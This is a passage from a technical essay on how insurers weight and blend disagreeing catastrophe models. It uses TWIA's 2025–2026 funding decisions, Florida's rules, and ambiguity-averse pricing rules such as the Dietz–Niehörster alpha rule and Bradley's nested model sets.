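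All four methods usually treat a weight as a degree of belief in a model. An insurer may also put extra weight on the model that predicts the largest losses out of caution, which is a separate decision covered in the next section.

### How little the record can decide

Suppose one model puts the annual chance of a very large loss at 1% and another puts it at 2%, and an insurer gives them equal weight. Fifty years then pass without such a loss. The chance of that is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, under the first model and 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, under the second. The first model's weight should therefore rise to 60.5/(60.5 + 36.4), or 62%, and the second's should fall to 38%.

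Fifty years without such a loss have lowered the blended probability from 1.5% to 1.38%. Raising the first model's weight to 95% would take about 290 years without one. If one such loss had occurred during the 50 years, the weights would be 45% and 55%, which would not strongly favor either model.

Insurers can get more data by testing a model on smaller or more frequent events, or by testing only one part of it. In the briefing that Murphy passed on, Aon compared how often four vendors' models, labelled A to D, produce a gust of at least 170 mph somewhere in TWIA's territory. Aon estimated that two or three hurricanes produced such gusts in Texas between 1900 and 2024. The weights in the table start out equal and are then updated on that record, with the storms treated as a Poisson process.

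| Model | Average gap between such storms | Expected number in 125 years | Weight if there were two | Weight if there were three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 years | 2.4 | 35% | 40% |
| B | 134 years | 0.9 | 23% | 10% |
| C | 61 years | 2.0 | 37% | 35% |
| D | 20 years | 6.3 | 5% | 15% |

Model D's rate for these storms is almost seven times model B's, yet 125 years of storm records can't rule out either. Model D would produce three or fewer such storms 13% of the time, and model B would produce two or more 24% of the time. The weights also depend on whether there were two storms or three, so one uncertain wind estimate, perhaps from before 1950, could halve B's weight or triple D's.

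Even these weights overstate the evidence. Vendors use the historical record to set their event rates, so testing the models against the same storms counts that record twice. Aon's comparison also used near-term rates, which may differ from the average over the past 125 years.

A good match on wind doesn't guarantee a good match on losses. Model B has the fewest extreme gusts but the highest vulnerability for newer houses, and these differences partly offset each other. An insurer that gave B a low weight because of its winds alone might be underweighting a reasonable loss estimate.

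### Matching past storms

Comparing modelled losses with claims tests the whole model at once. When Moody's RMS did this for past Florida storms, the model's total was only 3.1% too low, but its estimates for individual storms ranged from 73% too low to 33% too high.

The close match in total losses is some evidence that the model's average level of damage is about right. It doesn't show that the model can predict the cost of the next storm, which is what matters for reinsurance that pays per event. The match also isn't a fully independent test if the vendor tuned the model to some of the same claims.

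The useful sample size for testing a model's hazard is closer to the number of storms than the number of claims, so more claims don't necessarily help much. Moody's RMS used $6 billion of new claims to check version 25 of its hurricane model, but those claims come from a handful of storms. If the model gets one storm's winds wrong, it will get thousands of claims wrong in the same direction.

Rankings based on past losses can also change with the type of insurer and the period. Aon divided insurers' actual hurricane losses by the losses from each of three models, so a ratio above 1 means that the model underestimated losses. For US hurricanes from 2017 to 2022, the industry-wide ratios were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2, so the third model looks best. For insurers of unusual commercial risks, however, the third model was the worst, with a ratio of 2.0 against 1.6 and 1.5. From 2004 to 2022, it tied for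 best among those insurers, at 1.3. An insurer in this group that based its weights on the shorter period would therefore have given the third model less weight than one that used the longer period.

Validation is still worth doing because it can expose a model that is badly wrong for a particular kind of property and show what every model leaves out. But it can't justify giving a model a 40% weight rather than a 30% weight when estimating a 100-year loss.

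### Do the models' errors cancel?

Latchman's objection to Guy Carpenter's case for several models was that shared data makes their errors correlated. A formula shows how much this matters. If n models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their equally weighted average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

If the errors of four models are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is σ²/4, so the typical error is half that of a single model. With a correlation of 0.7, the variance is σ²(1 + 3 × 0.7)/4 = 0.775σ², and the typical error is only 12% lower than a single model's. Four such models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below 0.7σ².

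Nobody has measured the correlation for 100-year losses, so 0.7 is only an illustration. But the correlation is probably high, because the Cotality and Moody's RMS models draw on largely the same hurricane history. Cotality updated the landfall rates in version 25 of its hurricane model to match HURDAT2, the US government's hurricane record, through 2023. Moody's RMS updated its long-term rates by adding the 2021 and 2022 seasons and a reanalysis of 1966 to 1970.

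Correlation also makes the best weights very sensitive to small differences in accuracy. For two models with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on the first that minimises the variance of the blend is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the models are equally accurate, the first model's weight, w₁, is 50%. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.7, w₁ rises to 85% when the second model's typical error is 25% larger than the first's, and the second model should get no weight once its error is 43% larger. An insurer would need to know the models' relative accuracy quite precisely to choose among these weights, and the storm record isn't nearly good enough for that.

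Choosing the wrong weights may add little error. When the second model's error is 25% larger than the first's, equal weights give a typical error only 5% above that of the best possible blend. This is a decent argument for equal weights among models that have all passed a basic check. It also supports dropping a clearly inferior model, in line with Latchman's warning about blending good models with poor ones.

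Aon's comparison is a more direct test. For the whole industry in 2017 to 2022, the three-model blend had a ratio of 1.4, and the individual models ranged from 1.2 to 1.5. All three models underestimated losses, so averaging them couldn't remove the error. Aon attributes part of the gap to factors outside the models, such as claims-handling costs and houses insured for less than they would cost to rebuild. An insurer has to add those costs separately, because changing the weights can't account for them.

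Two Texas storms show when averaging helps. For each storm, TWIA's board papers compare an estimate of what it would cost the association today with the losses from rerunning it in two models on the current portfolio.

| Storm | Past loss in today's terms | Verisk | RMS | Average of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey (2017) | $1.98bn | $2.64bn | $1.62bn | $2.13bn |
| Ike (2008) | $4.25bn | $1.79bn | $1.23bn | $1.51bn |

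For Harvey, one model's estimate was too high and the other's was too low, and their average was 8% too high. For Ike, both estimates were far too low, and their average was 64% too low. RMS was closer on Harvey and Verisk was closer on Ike, so these two storms don't show which model deserves more weight.

The comparison is rough because each past loss is an updated industry total multiplied by TWIA's market share at the time, while the models use its current portfolio. Some of the gap for Ike may therefore come from changes in what TWIA insures.

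Latchman also objected that averaging discards information. The average does, but an insurer can keep the separate results. Aon gave TWIA's board all four curves and showed how the models differ in where they put storms. Model A, for example, has the highest winds on the northern Texas coast and the lowest in the south, while model D has the reverse. These differences could help an insurer decide where to look for errors, and they are lost only if the insurer reports the blend alone.

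### A small market, and choosing a model for its answer

TWIA's four models come from Verisk, Moody's RMS, Cotality and Aon's Impact Forecasting. The market is less varied than this list suggests. Aon told TWIA that reinsurers and capital-market investors favour Moody's and Verisk, and TWIA's chief actuary told the board that these two are the most accepted models (TWIA, 2025).

An insurer's choice of weights has limited benefits. If it gives more weight to a model that estimates low losses, it can decide to buy less reinsurance, but reinsurers that use Moody's or Verisk won't charge less for each dollar of cover as a result. If both of those models understate the same risk, many reinsurers will be short of money after the same storm.

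When there are several respected models, people can also choose one because it gives the answer they want, a practice known as model shopping. In TWIA's 2026 board papers, for example, Verisk's model estimates the association's average annual loss at $465 million with long-term hurricane rates, and Cotality's estimates it at $296 million. Someone could have cited a recognised model to argue for either higher or lower premiums.

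Weights make it harder to detect model shopping, the practice of choosing models for the results they give. Someone can reduce a model's weight from 25% to 10% instead of openly rejecting it, and there is usually too little evidence to prove the new weight wrong.

### How Texas set its 2025 funding

In 2025, Texas law required TWIA to have enough funding to cover its 100-year loss for the year, but didn't prescribe how to calculate that loss. TWIA (2025) prepared a draft resolution for the board's February meeting with a blank next to each model's name for its weight. The board also had to choose between long-term and near-term hurricane rates and decide whether to include the cost of handling claims.

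TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives 100-year losses from the four models that range from $4.96 billion to $7.18 billion with long-term rates. The table shows these alongside the following year's figures, which are 50-year losses because the law had changed by then.

| Model | 100-year loss for 2025 | 2025 weight | 50-year loss for 2026 | 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | $7.18bn | 0% | $4.65bn | 20% |
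| RMS | $6.19bn | 25% | $3.86bn | 30% |
| Cotality | $5.54bn | 25% | $3.24bn | 20% |
| Impact Forecasting | $4.96bn | 50% | $3.35bn | 30% |
| Blend | $5.41bn | | $3.74bn | |
| Blend plus 15% for handling claims | $6.23bn | | $4.31bn | |

The day before the meeting, Middleton (2025), a state senator from the coast, urged the board in *TWIA Public Comment* to adopt the lowest figure, which came from Impact Forecasting. Less reinsurance would save TWIA millions of dollars, which could go into its catastrophe reserve fund. Middleton called the PML "a floor, not a ceiling" and pointed out that the board could buy more cover later.

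Using Impact Forecasting's model alone would have given a requirement of about $5.71 billion after the 15% addition, $520 million less than the board eventually chose. TWIA's reinsurance that year cost 9.9% of the cover it provided, so the lower requirement would have saved roughly $50 million a year, and probably less, because the highest layers usually cost less per dollar of cover. But whichever model gave the lowest loss would have saved money, so the saving is no reason to think that Impact Forecasting's estimate was right.

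The option to buy more cover later also changed who would pay for it. TWIA pays for reinsurance up to the required level out of its own funds. According to TWIA (2025), its member insurance companies must pay for any cover above that level and can't recover the cost from policyholders. A lower PML therefore shifts the cost of extra cover from TWIA to the insurers, if anyone buys it.

According to the minutes in TWIA's May papers, Esther Grossman, an insurance industry representative on the board, then moved to give each model a weight of 25%. She had said that she didn't want Texas to end up underfunded like California. The motion failed three to two, with both industry representatives voting for it and the three members who represented the coast and the rest of the state voting against it.

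Tim Garrett, one of the three, then proposed 50% for Impact Forecasting, 25% each for RMS and Cotality, and nothing for Verisk. The proposal passed unanimously, and the minutes give no reason for the weights. They favored the model with the lowest loss, Impact Forecasting, and excluded the one with the highest, Verisk. This doesn't prove that anyone chose the weights to get a low number, but a board that wanted to rule out that suspicion would have recorded a technical reason.

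Equal weights would have raised the requirement by $636 million, to $6.86 billion. TWIA (2025) announced a final figure of $6.227 billion. It already had $2 billion of funding under state law and $2.5 billion in multi-year catastrophe bonds and reinsurance, so it set out to buy another $1.727 billion of cover.

Changing the weights affected TWIA's requirement more than a year of rapid growth did. Total policy limits had risen by about 20%, yet the requirement fell from $6.5 billion in 2024 to $6.227 billion. With the 2024 weights, it would have risen to about $7.4 billion. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) nonetheless includes an April complaint, made in support of a bill by Middleton, that the board had substantially increased the PML from prior years.

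### A new rule for 2026

Later in 2025 the legislature lowered the required funding from a 100-year loss to a 50-year loss. It also allowed the state's insurance commissioner to approve TWIA's method or adopt a different one by 1 February each year. The board asked its actuarial committee to recommend a method first.

In October, the committee settled the method without picking a number. It judged all four models valid. Its rule gives 20% each to the models with the highest and lowest losses, and 30% to each of the two in the middle. Florida's state hurricane fund uses a similar method, and Aon gave weights of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15% as an example. The full board unanimously adopted the rule in November, and the commissioner chose not to intervene.

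The board voted before the final results existed. Aon presented those results in February 2026, based on TWIA's policies as of 30 November. Voting first makes it harder to choose weights to get a preferred answer, but the members had some idea of what to expect. The October briefing had shown estimates for August's policies, with the models in the same order as in the final results.

The final requirement was $4.305 billion. TWIA planned to have $2.28 billion of reinsurance and catastrophe bonds in addition to $2 billion of statutory funding (TWIA, 2026). The table applies every set of weights TWIA has used since 2021 to the same model results, with 15% added for handling claims.

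| Year of the weights | Weights | Requirement on 2025's 100-year losses | Requirement on 2026's 50-year losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RMS 50%, Verisk 50% | $7.69bn | $4.90bn |
| 2022 | 25% each | $6.86bn | $4.34bn |
| 2023 | RMS 100% | $7.12bn | $4.44bn |
| 2024 | RMS 75%, Verisk 25% | $7.40bn | $4.67bn |
| 2025 | Impact Forecasting 50%, RMS 25%, Cotality 25% | $6.23bn | $3.97bn |
| 2026 | 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% by rank | $6.84bn | $4.31bn |

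The 2025 weights give the lowest figure in both columns. The 2026 rule gives nearly the same result as equal weights, only $39 million lower for 2026. Other choices mattered more. Near-term hurricane rates would have added $316 million, and keeping the 100-year standard would have raised the requirement to $7.07 billion. Raising the allowance for handling claims from 15% to 16% would have added $37 million, about the same as the difference between ranked and equal weights. Artemis' *TWIA committee recommends model weights to set PML* (2025) reported that one committee member put the actual cost at slightly over 16%.

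TWIA uses a severity blend, but a frequency blend would have given nearly the same result here. Each model's curve gives a probability of a loss above $3.74 billion, and the average of these probabilities, using the 2026 weights, is also about 2%.

The ranked weights can't represent belief in any particular model, because a model's rank can change along the curve. Verisk has the highest 50-year loss of the four models, but RMS has the highest 10,000-year loss and Verisk only the third highest. Ranked weights suit a board that needs one number each year, but an insurer that needs a full set of simulated years should attach its weights to named models.

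Giving the extremes less weight also assumes that the true figure is more likely to be in the middle. Artemis described the committee as wanting to avoid both the highest and the lowest figures. If all the models tend to be too low, the highest one may be the closest. Aon's comparison for 2017 to 2022 gives this some support, since actual losses across the industry were 1.4 times the blend. For regional insurers, the group most like TWIA, the ratio was only 1.1, and a 15% addition would cover that gap.

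### What Florida allows

Florida controls the models more tightly. Under the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), an insurer may not modify a hurricane model that the commission has accepted when using it in a rate filing. Under the same section, insurers may use a straight average of model results for personal residential flood insurance.

The Florida Statutes' *Rate standards* (2025) let residential insurers use a straight or weighted average of two or more accepted hurricane models. An insurer that uses a weighted average must give the regulator an actuarial justification showing that the resulting rate is reasonable, adequate and fair. For flood, the law mentions only a straight average.

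A Florida insurer can combine hurricane models in its rate filings, but it can't modify them. If its own claims show that a model overstates damage to a certain type of house, the insurer can't scale down that part of the model, even if the evidence is good. It can average the model with others or use a different one. The rule prevents insurers from making adjustments for convenience, but it also rules out some sound adjustments.

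The insurer must also average the models in the same way throughout the state. Otherwise, it could use whichever model gives the highest loss in each county. Suppose the average annual loss is $100 million in one county and $60 million in another under model A, and the reverse under model B. Both models total $160 million, but picking the higher figure in each county gives $200 million, which is more than either model's total.

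Insurers still have some room to shop among models. With four accepted models, an insurer can calculate all 15 possible straight averages, counting each model on its own, before it files. Florida's regulator can reject a rate as excessive or inadequate, but the law doesn't require a special justification for a straight average.

### Records, sign-off and model updates

Texas requires TWIA to disclose the models and versions it used, the date and size of the portfolio, all the settings, each model's result, the weights, and any later adjustments. An outsider can reproduce the final number from this information, and the tables above depend on disclosures like these. The most important omission is that TWIA doesn't have to give its reasons for the weights. A sentence on each model would be enough for next year's board to see whether the reasons still hold.

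Published records also need checking. TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2026 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner* correctly gives the blend before claims costs as $3,743,571,776, but one row labels it a "one-in-100-year" loss. The next row correctly describes it as a 50-year loss. Artemis' *TWIA Board approve new catastrophe model weights* (2025) reported that RMS would get 20% and Cotality 30%, but the rule gave RMS 30% and Cotality 20%. Weights assigned by rank are easy to misreport unless the insurer publishes each model's name with its weight.

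The people who approve the weights should be able to explain them, and they should know if any of them stands to profit from the choice. Texas law addresses one such conflict by barring TWIA from buying reinsurance from any insurer or broker involved in running the models it relies on, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *TWIA overview*. Aon runs those models, so TWIA buys its reinsurance through a different broker, Gallagher Re. The law doesn't remove every conflict. Aon presented its own model alongside its competitors', and the board members represented groups that would pay different shares of the cost.

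An insurer may also approve weights for models that it hasn't tested itself. TWIA's *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2025) states that the association has not directly verified the accuracy of its four models. As part of complying with the actuarial standard on catastrophe modelling, it relies on the vendors' documents and their submissions to Florida's commission. This is understandable for an organisation without its own meteorologists and engineers, but a review for Florida can't establish that a model is right for Texas, especially for thunderstorms or for houses built to TWIA's rules.

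Weights need review whenever a vendor updates its model. Murphy's memo includes Aon's results from running the old and new versions of each model on the same portfolio, which separates the effect of the updates from growth in the number of houses. Cotality's 100-year loss fell by 9% and RMS's by 6%, while Verisk's rose by less than 1%. With the 2025 weights, the updates alone would have cut TWIA's 100-year requirement from $6.23 billion to $5.98 billion.

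A model update can also change the weights automatically. On that portfolio, Cotality's 50-year loss was higher than Impact Forecasting's before Cotality updated its model and lower afterward. Under TWIA's ranked rule, Cotality's weight would drop from 30% to 20% and Impact Forecasting's would rise from 20% to 30%, even though Impact Forecasting's model had not changed.

An insurer needs to check more than one point on the curve. Verisk's update barely moved TWIA's 100-year loss but raised its average annual loss by 11%, from $387 million to $430 million. An insurer that looked only at the 100-year loss might miss a good reason to revisit its premiums.

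Florida law requires the commission to revise its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year and its flood standards at least every four years. It also bars insurers from using a model in a rate filing more than 120 days after the model's acceptance expires. An insurer elsewhere could review its weights on a similar timetable, and sooner after any major model update or large storm. It should agree on the method before it sees the new results, as TWIA did for 2026, and run the old blend alongside the new one for a year to show the effect of the change.

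## Setting capital and prices when models disagree

Once an insurer has chosen its weights, it can read a single 200-year loss off the blended curve, hold that much capital and charge enough to pay for it. Critics argue that the blended curve hides how much the models disagree, which matters for setting both capital and prices. Dietz and Niehörster cite estimates of the 250-year insured loss from a Florida hurricane that ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion. If insurers prepared for the midpoint of about $100 billion, they might have nearly twice the money they need or only two-thirds of it.

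The two exponential models from the comparison of blends show how this affects the risk of ruin, meaning a loss larger than the insurer's capital. With equal weights, the frequency blend has a 200-year loss of $478 million. An insurer that holds this much has a 0.5% chance of ruin each year, but the blended curve doesn't show that this is the average of 0.08% if model A is right and 0.92% if model B is right. To keep the chance at or below 0.5% under both models, the insurer would need $599 million. If capital costs 10% a year, the extra $121 million costs about $12 million a year, which is large compared with an AAL of $15 million.

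### Ambiguity aversion

Ambiguity means having several defensible probability estimates and no agreed way to choose among them. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a bet that shows how people react to it. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, picks an urn, and wins a prize if a ball of that colour comes out.

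Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Such people are ambiguity-averse, which means they will give something up to avoid a bet whose odds they don't know.

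A player who prefers one urn is arguably making a mistake, because flipping a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning with either urn. An insurer can't choose its side with a coin flip, because it always has the same side of the bet and loses money when the disaster happens.

Insurers charge for ambiguity. In a series of studies beginning in 1989, Robin Hogarth, Howard Kunreuther and other researchers asked participants, mostly actuaries, underwriters and other insurance professionals, to price hypothetical contracts. The participants consistently quoted higher prices when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when they had a precise estimate. In a 1992 mail survey, most of the actuaries who explained their method started from the expected loss, and the majority of those then made a rough adjustment for ambiguity, such as adding 25%.

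Laure Cabantous found some evidence in 2007 that insurers raise prices more when experts give precise but conflicting estimates than when the experts agree on an imprecise one. For example, two models might give conflicting estimates of 0.1% and 1.9% for the annual chance of a flood, or both might give the range between those figures. Insurers that license several catastrophe models usually face conflicting estimates, since each vendor supplies its own exact curve.

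These contracts were hypothetical, so the results may not carry over to real prices. A higher price also doesn't prove that an insurer dislikes ambiguity for its own sake. Berger and Kunreuther showed in 1994 that an ordinary risk-averse insurer, one that maximises expected utility, will charge extra for ambiguity if and only if the ambiguity makes the risks in its portfolio more correlated. An uncertain flood rate had this effect in the earlier example of 100,000 contracts. They also showed, under special assumptions, that an insurer will charge extra for ambiguity if it maximises expected profit but has to keep its chance of ruin below a limit. This second explanation fits the other experimental results better, and it resembles how insurers work, because regulations such as the European Union's Solvency II impose such a limit.

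### A rule with an explicit level of caution

Dietz and Walker turned the second account into a pricing rule in 2019, and Dietz and Niehörster applied it to hurricanes. The premium has two parts:

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × added capital.

The added capital is the extra amount the insurer must hold to stay within its limit on ruin after it takes on the contract. If the models disagree, the expected loss is the average of their AALs, weighted by the insurer's belief in each model. The capital depends only on the most and least pessimistic models:

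capital = α × highest estimate + (1 − α) × lowest estimate.

Here α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. The insurer holds enough capital for the most pessimistic model when α = 1, and only enough for the most optimistic model when α = 0.

For the Florida homes, Dietz and Niehörster assumed that capital costs 10% a year and must cover the 200-year loss. The 15 models differ only in their hurricane rates, which come from different climate models and statistical methods. A single simplified RMS model calculates the losses. The second case covers 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. It uses one hurricane model and six vulnerability functions, which differ in their assumptions about how well built or reinforced the houses are.

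| Basis for the premium | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest single model | $8.8bn | $469,580 |
| Frequency blend, equal weights | about $9.8bn | about $720,000 |
| Severity blend, equal weights | about $10.5bn | about $860,000 |
| Rule with α = 0.5 | $11.3bn | $934,322 |
| Rule with α = 1 | $13.6bn | $1,332,091 |
| Highest single model | $16.3bn | about $1.4m |

The figures for the blends come from dividing the premium at α = 0.5 by the multipliers that Dietz and Niehörster report. For Florida, these are 1.15 for the frequency blend and 1.08 for the severity blend. The frequency blend figure is approximate, because their 2019 working paper also gives it as $1.8 billion below the α = 0.5 premium, which would make it $9.5 billion.

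The Florida premium at α = 0.5 consists of an expected loss of $3.8 billion and a capital charge of $7.5 billion, which is 10% of about $75 billion in capital. At α = 1 the capital rises to about $98 billion, the 200-year loss in the most pessimistic model, but the rule still uses the average AAL of $3.8 billion. The most pessimistic model alone would give a premium of $16.3 billion, because its AAL is also higher, at about $6.5 billion.

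The main difference between α and a model weight is that α lets an insurer state separately how much of the premium reflects its beliefs and how much reflects caution. If the insurer instead gives a pessimistic model extra weight out of caution, it raises its expected loss as well as its capital, and can no longer tell how much of the premium comes from caution.

The premiums aren't realistic quotes, because both cases assume the insurer has no other business and the contract has to pay for all the capital behind it. An insurer that already covered Japanese earthquakes would need to add less capital. The Florida case also leaves out disagreement about vulnerability, and including it would probably widen the range.

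### Does the rule average probabilities or losses?

The article describes the rule inconsistently. The text describes a weighted average of the highest and lowest losses at a given probability, as in the formula above, but the article's own formula averages the highest and lowest probabilities at a given loss, then finds the loss at which that average falls to 0.5%. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, also averages the probabilities. The two versions give different results for the same reason that severity and frequency blends do. With the two exponential models and α = 0.5, averaging the losses gives capital of $449 million and averaging the probabilities gives $478 million.

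The Dominica results show which version produced the published premiums. Dietz and Niehörster increased the weight on the most pessimistic vulnerability function, which assumes houses have no storm protection, and split the remaining weight equally among the other five. The frequency blend's premium was higher than the α = 0.5 premium only when the weight on the most pessimistic function exceeded 69%.

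The threshold couldn't be higher than 50% if the rule averaged probabilities. At α = 0.5, the rule would give half the weight to the highest probability and half to the lowest. A frequency blend with 50% on the most pessimistic function gives the other half to five functions, whose average can't be below the lowest, so it would already require at least as much capital as the rule. Unless there is an error elsewhere, the published premiums must come from averaging losses. An insurer that used the printed formula would get a premium for Dominica lower than $934,322.

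### Do blends seek out ambiguity?

In both cases, both blends gave lower premiums than the rule did at α = 0.5. In their 2019 working paper, Dietz and Niehörster treated α = 0.5 as neutral and concluded that blending can lead an insurer to price contracts as if it sought ambiguity. In the 2020 journal version, they made the weaker claim that blending can imply "relatively low aversion to ambiguity, possibly ambiguity seeking".

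The journal version also adds a condition that explains the change. An α of 0.5 marks the boundary between ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking if the set of models is symmetric, meaning that every model above the centre has a counterpart equally far below it. Suppose five models give losses of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 200. Their average is 110, but the midpoint between the highest and lowest is 140. An insurer that holds 110 has averaged its models and would not normally be called ambiguity-seeking, even though 110 is below the midpoint. The Florida models are lopsided in the same way, because one of them gives much higher 200-year losses than the rest.

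If the rule averages losses, we can calculate the α that would give each blend's premium. It is roughly 0.2 for the frequency blends in the two cases, and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the severity blends. The weights that TWIA's board chose for 2025 correspond to an α of about 0.2. For the two exponential models, the equally weighted frequency blend corresponds to an α of 0.6, and since the blending method is the same, the higher α comes from the models.

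The stronger claim in the working paper therefore doesn't hold in general. An insurer that treats its frequency blend as its probability of loss, and has no further concern about model disagreement, is neutral towards ambiguity by definition. But a blend includes no adjustment for caution, and that criticism is still important. Insurers that want such an adjustment have to add it separately, and many use a rule of thumb.

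### Objections to the α rule

Under this rule, capital depends only on the two extreme models. Dietz and Niehörster recalculated the Florida premium 15 times, leaving out a different model each time, and it barely changed unless the missing model was one of the extremes. Ten new models in the middle of the range would be good evidence that the extremes are wrong, but they wouldn't change the capital. The other models are still needed to estimate the expected loss. Using only the two extremes greatly overstates it, because the model with the lowest 200-year loss has quite a high average annual loss.

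An outlier can therefore dominate the result. Without the most pessimistic Florida model, the premium at α = 0.5 falls from $11.3 billion to $10.07 billion. The severity blend is then slightly higher, at $10.11 billion, while the frequency blend is still lower, at $9.3 billion. This sensitivity also gives an insurer a reason to find fault with the most pessimistic model or not to license it, much like the model shopping that weights allow. The problem may be smaller at long return periods. The Florida models' relative disagreement is smaller for the 500-year loss than for the 200-year loss, and moving from α = 0.5 to α = 1 adds 16% to the premium at 500 years and 20% at 200 years.

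Nobody knows what α should be. The experiments on ambiguity didn't measure it, because they didn't include questions about capital. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer calculate its premiums for several values of α and choose the one it is comfortable with. They consider values between 0.5 and 1 plausible for an insurer that wants to be fairly averse to ambiguity. This approach is reasonable for a private company spending its own money, but less satisfactory for a regulator or a public insurer, which would have to defend the value to the people who pay for it.

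The set of models may also be incomplete, and then even α = 1 isn't the worst case. In Aon's comparison for 2017 to 2022, actual hurricane losses exceeded even the highest of the three models' estimates, partly because of costs that the models don't cover. Economists have begun to develop theories of "awareness of unawareness", in which people know that their list of possibilities has gaps. These theories all allow for extra caution, and some require it, but an insurer can't yet use them to calculate how much extra caution to apply.

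Dietz and Niehörster accept that an insurer could reasonably multiply its premium by a rule-of-thumb factor if it suspects that losses could exceed those in every model. They would reserve such factors for this purpose and use α to account for disagreement among the known models. An insurer that follows this advice can explain what each addition to the premium is for, although the size of the factor is still a guess.

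### Matching the set of models to the stakes

Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that rules like this one take the set of models as given, when the insurer must first decide which models to include. If the insurer includes every candidate model and every plausible setting, the range will be so wide that a cautious rule produces premiums nobody would pay. Including only a few gives a usable price but little confidence that the truth lies within the range.

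Bradley also doubts that weighted averaging solves the problem. It makes sense only under particular conditions, such as when the models make similar structural assumptions, and many catastrophe models don't. Weights are also hard to justify, because there are few storms to test models against and so many ways to score a model's performance that almost any reasonable set of weights will be the best by one of them.

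Bradley instead proposes arranging the models in nested sets. The smallest set contains only the models with the best scientific support, and each larger set adds others. A claim that holds for every model in a larger set deserves more confidence but is less precise. For example, a town might have low confidence that its chance of flooding is exactly 25% and medium confidence that the chance is between 20% and 30%.

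The insurer then chooses the highest chance of ruin it will accept, such as 0.5%, and how confident it needs to be that its actual chance of ruin is no higher. The required confidence determines how large a set of models it uses. The insurer holds the smallest amount of capital that keeps the chance of ruin within the limit under every model in the set.

Suppose the best-supported model gives a 200-year loss of $300 million, the models in the next set go up to $400 million, and the full collection goes up to $600 million. If capital costs 10% a year, holding enough for each of these three levels of confidence costs $30 million, $40 million and $60 million a year. An insurer might accept the first level for a small contract where it could absorb a mistake, and insist on the third if a mistake would bankrupt the company. Using the highest loss in the chosen set is the same as setting α = 1,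 so the insurer expresses its caution through the size of the set rather than through α.

Bradley sets prices with a formula common in catastrophe reinsurance, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss. The insurer calculates this price under every model in its set and takes the highest. In practice, competition sets the market price, so an insurer mainly uses the calculation to decide how much business to accept. Suppose the best estimates for hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan are identical, but the evidence on hurricanes is much stronger. The insurer would need a higher price for the earthquake cover. If the market paid the same for both, the insurer should prefer the hurricane cover, unless it already had so much hurricane business that adding earthquake cover would spread its risk.

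The same reasoning gives insurers another motive to buy reinsurance. In Bradley's example, a cautious insurer considers three loss curves and needs about $10 million to keep its chance of ruin below 0.2%. A reinsurer that uses only one of the curves needs $8 million. To cover the losses between the 5% and 0.2% points, the insurer would have to set aside $7 million and the reinsurer only $5 million. If capital costs 10% a year, reinsuring these losses saves $200,000 a year, which the two companies can share.

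That saving may not be real. Both companies gain if the reinsurer needs less capital because it has better evidence or a more diversified portfolio. But if it has just ignored two of the three curves, the same risk has moved to a company less prepared for it.

Bradley's proposal improves on the α rule because it lets scientific evidence affect how much an extreme model counts. An outlier with poor support affects only the decisions that need the most confidence. But the proposal still requires someone to rank the models, a job Bradley assigns to scientists, and insurers would need such a ranking for the models they license. Without one, an insurer could drop an inconvenient model from its set as easily as it could cut the model's weight.

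### Using every model and its weight

The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, uses all the models and the insurer's belief in each one. The insurer calculates the expected result under each model, applies a function that makes bad results count for more, and averages the answers using the model weights. If Lᵢ is the expected loss under model i and wᵢ is its weight, a simple version for an insurer that is neutral towards ordinary risk is

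adjusted loss = (1/a) × ln(sum of wᵢ × exp(a × Lᵢ)).

The number a represents aversion to ambiguity. When a is close to zero, the result is the ordinary weighted average. As a grows, the result approaches the highest of the models' losses.

The two exponential models have AALs of $10 million and $20 million. With a = 0.1 per million dollars and equal weights, the adjusted loss is $16.2 million, compared with a weighted average of $15 million. With a 10% weight on the more pessimistic model, the adjusted loss is $11.6 million, compared with a weighted average of $11 million. A rule that uses only the more pessimistic model would give $20 million in both cases.

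This deals with the outlier problem because a model that few people believe has little effect. But the insurer again needs defensible weights, which storm records can't supply. It also needs a complete set of models and a value for a, which is no easier to find than α.

### Contracts designed for the worst model

Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, apply these ideas to the design of a whole reinsurance programme. They look for the division of losses with the best worst-case result across the models. Five participants share the losses: a pool of primary insurers, two reinsurers, investors in a catastrophe bond, and a public backstop that can cover losses between 130 billion and 175 billion. The numbers are illustrative.

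| Model | Average annual loss | Chance of more than 90 billion | Chance of more than 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor | 12.9 billion | 1.02% | 0.42% |
| Second vendor | 20.2 billion | 0.80% | 0.19% |
| Climate-conditioned | 17.7 billion | 2.07% | 0.90% |

The second vendor's model has the highest average loss but the lowest chance of an extreme loss, so no model is the most pessimistic for every purpose. The first vendor's model never affects the result, because the climate-conditioned model gives at least as high a probability of exceeding any given loss.

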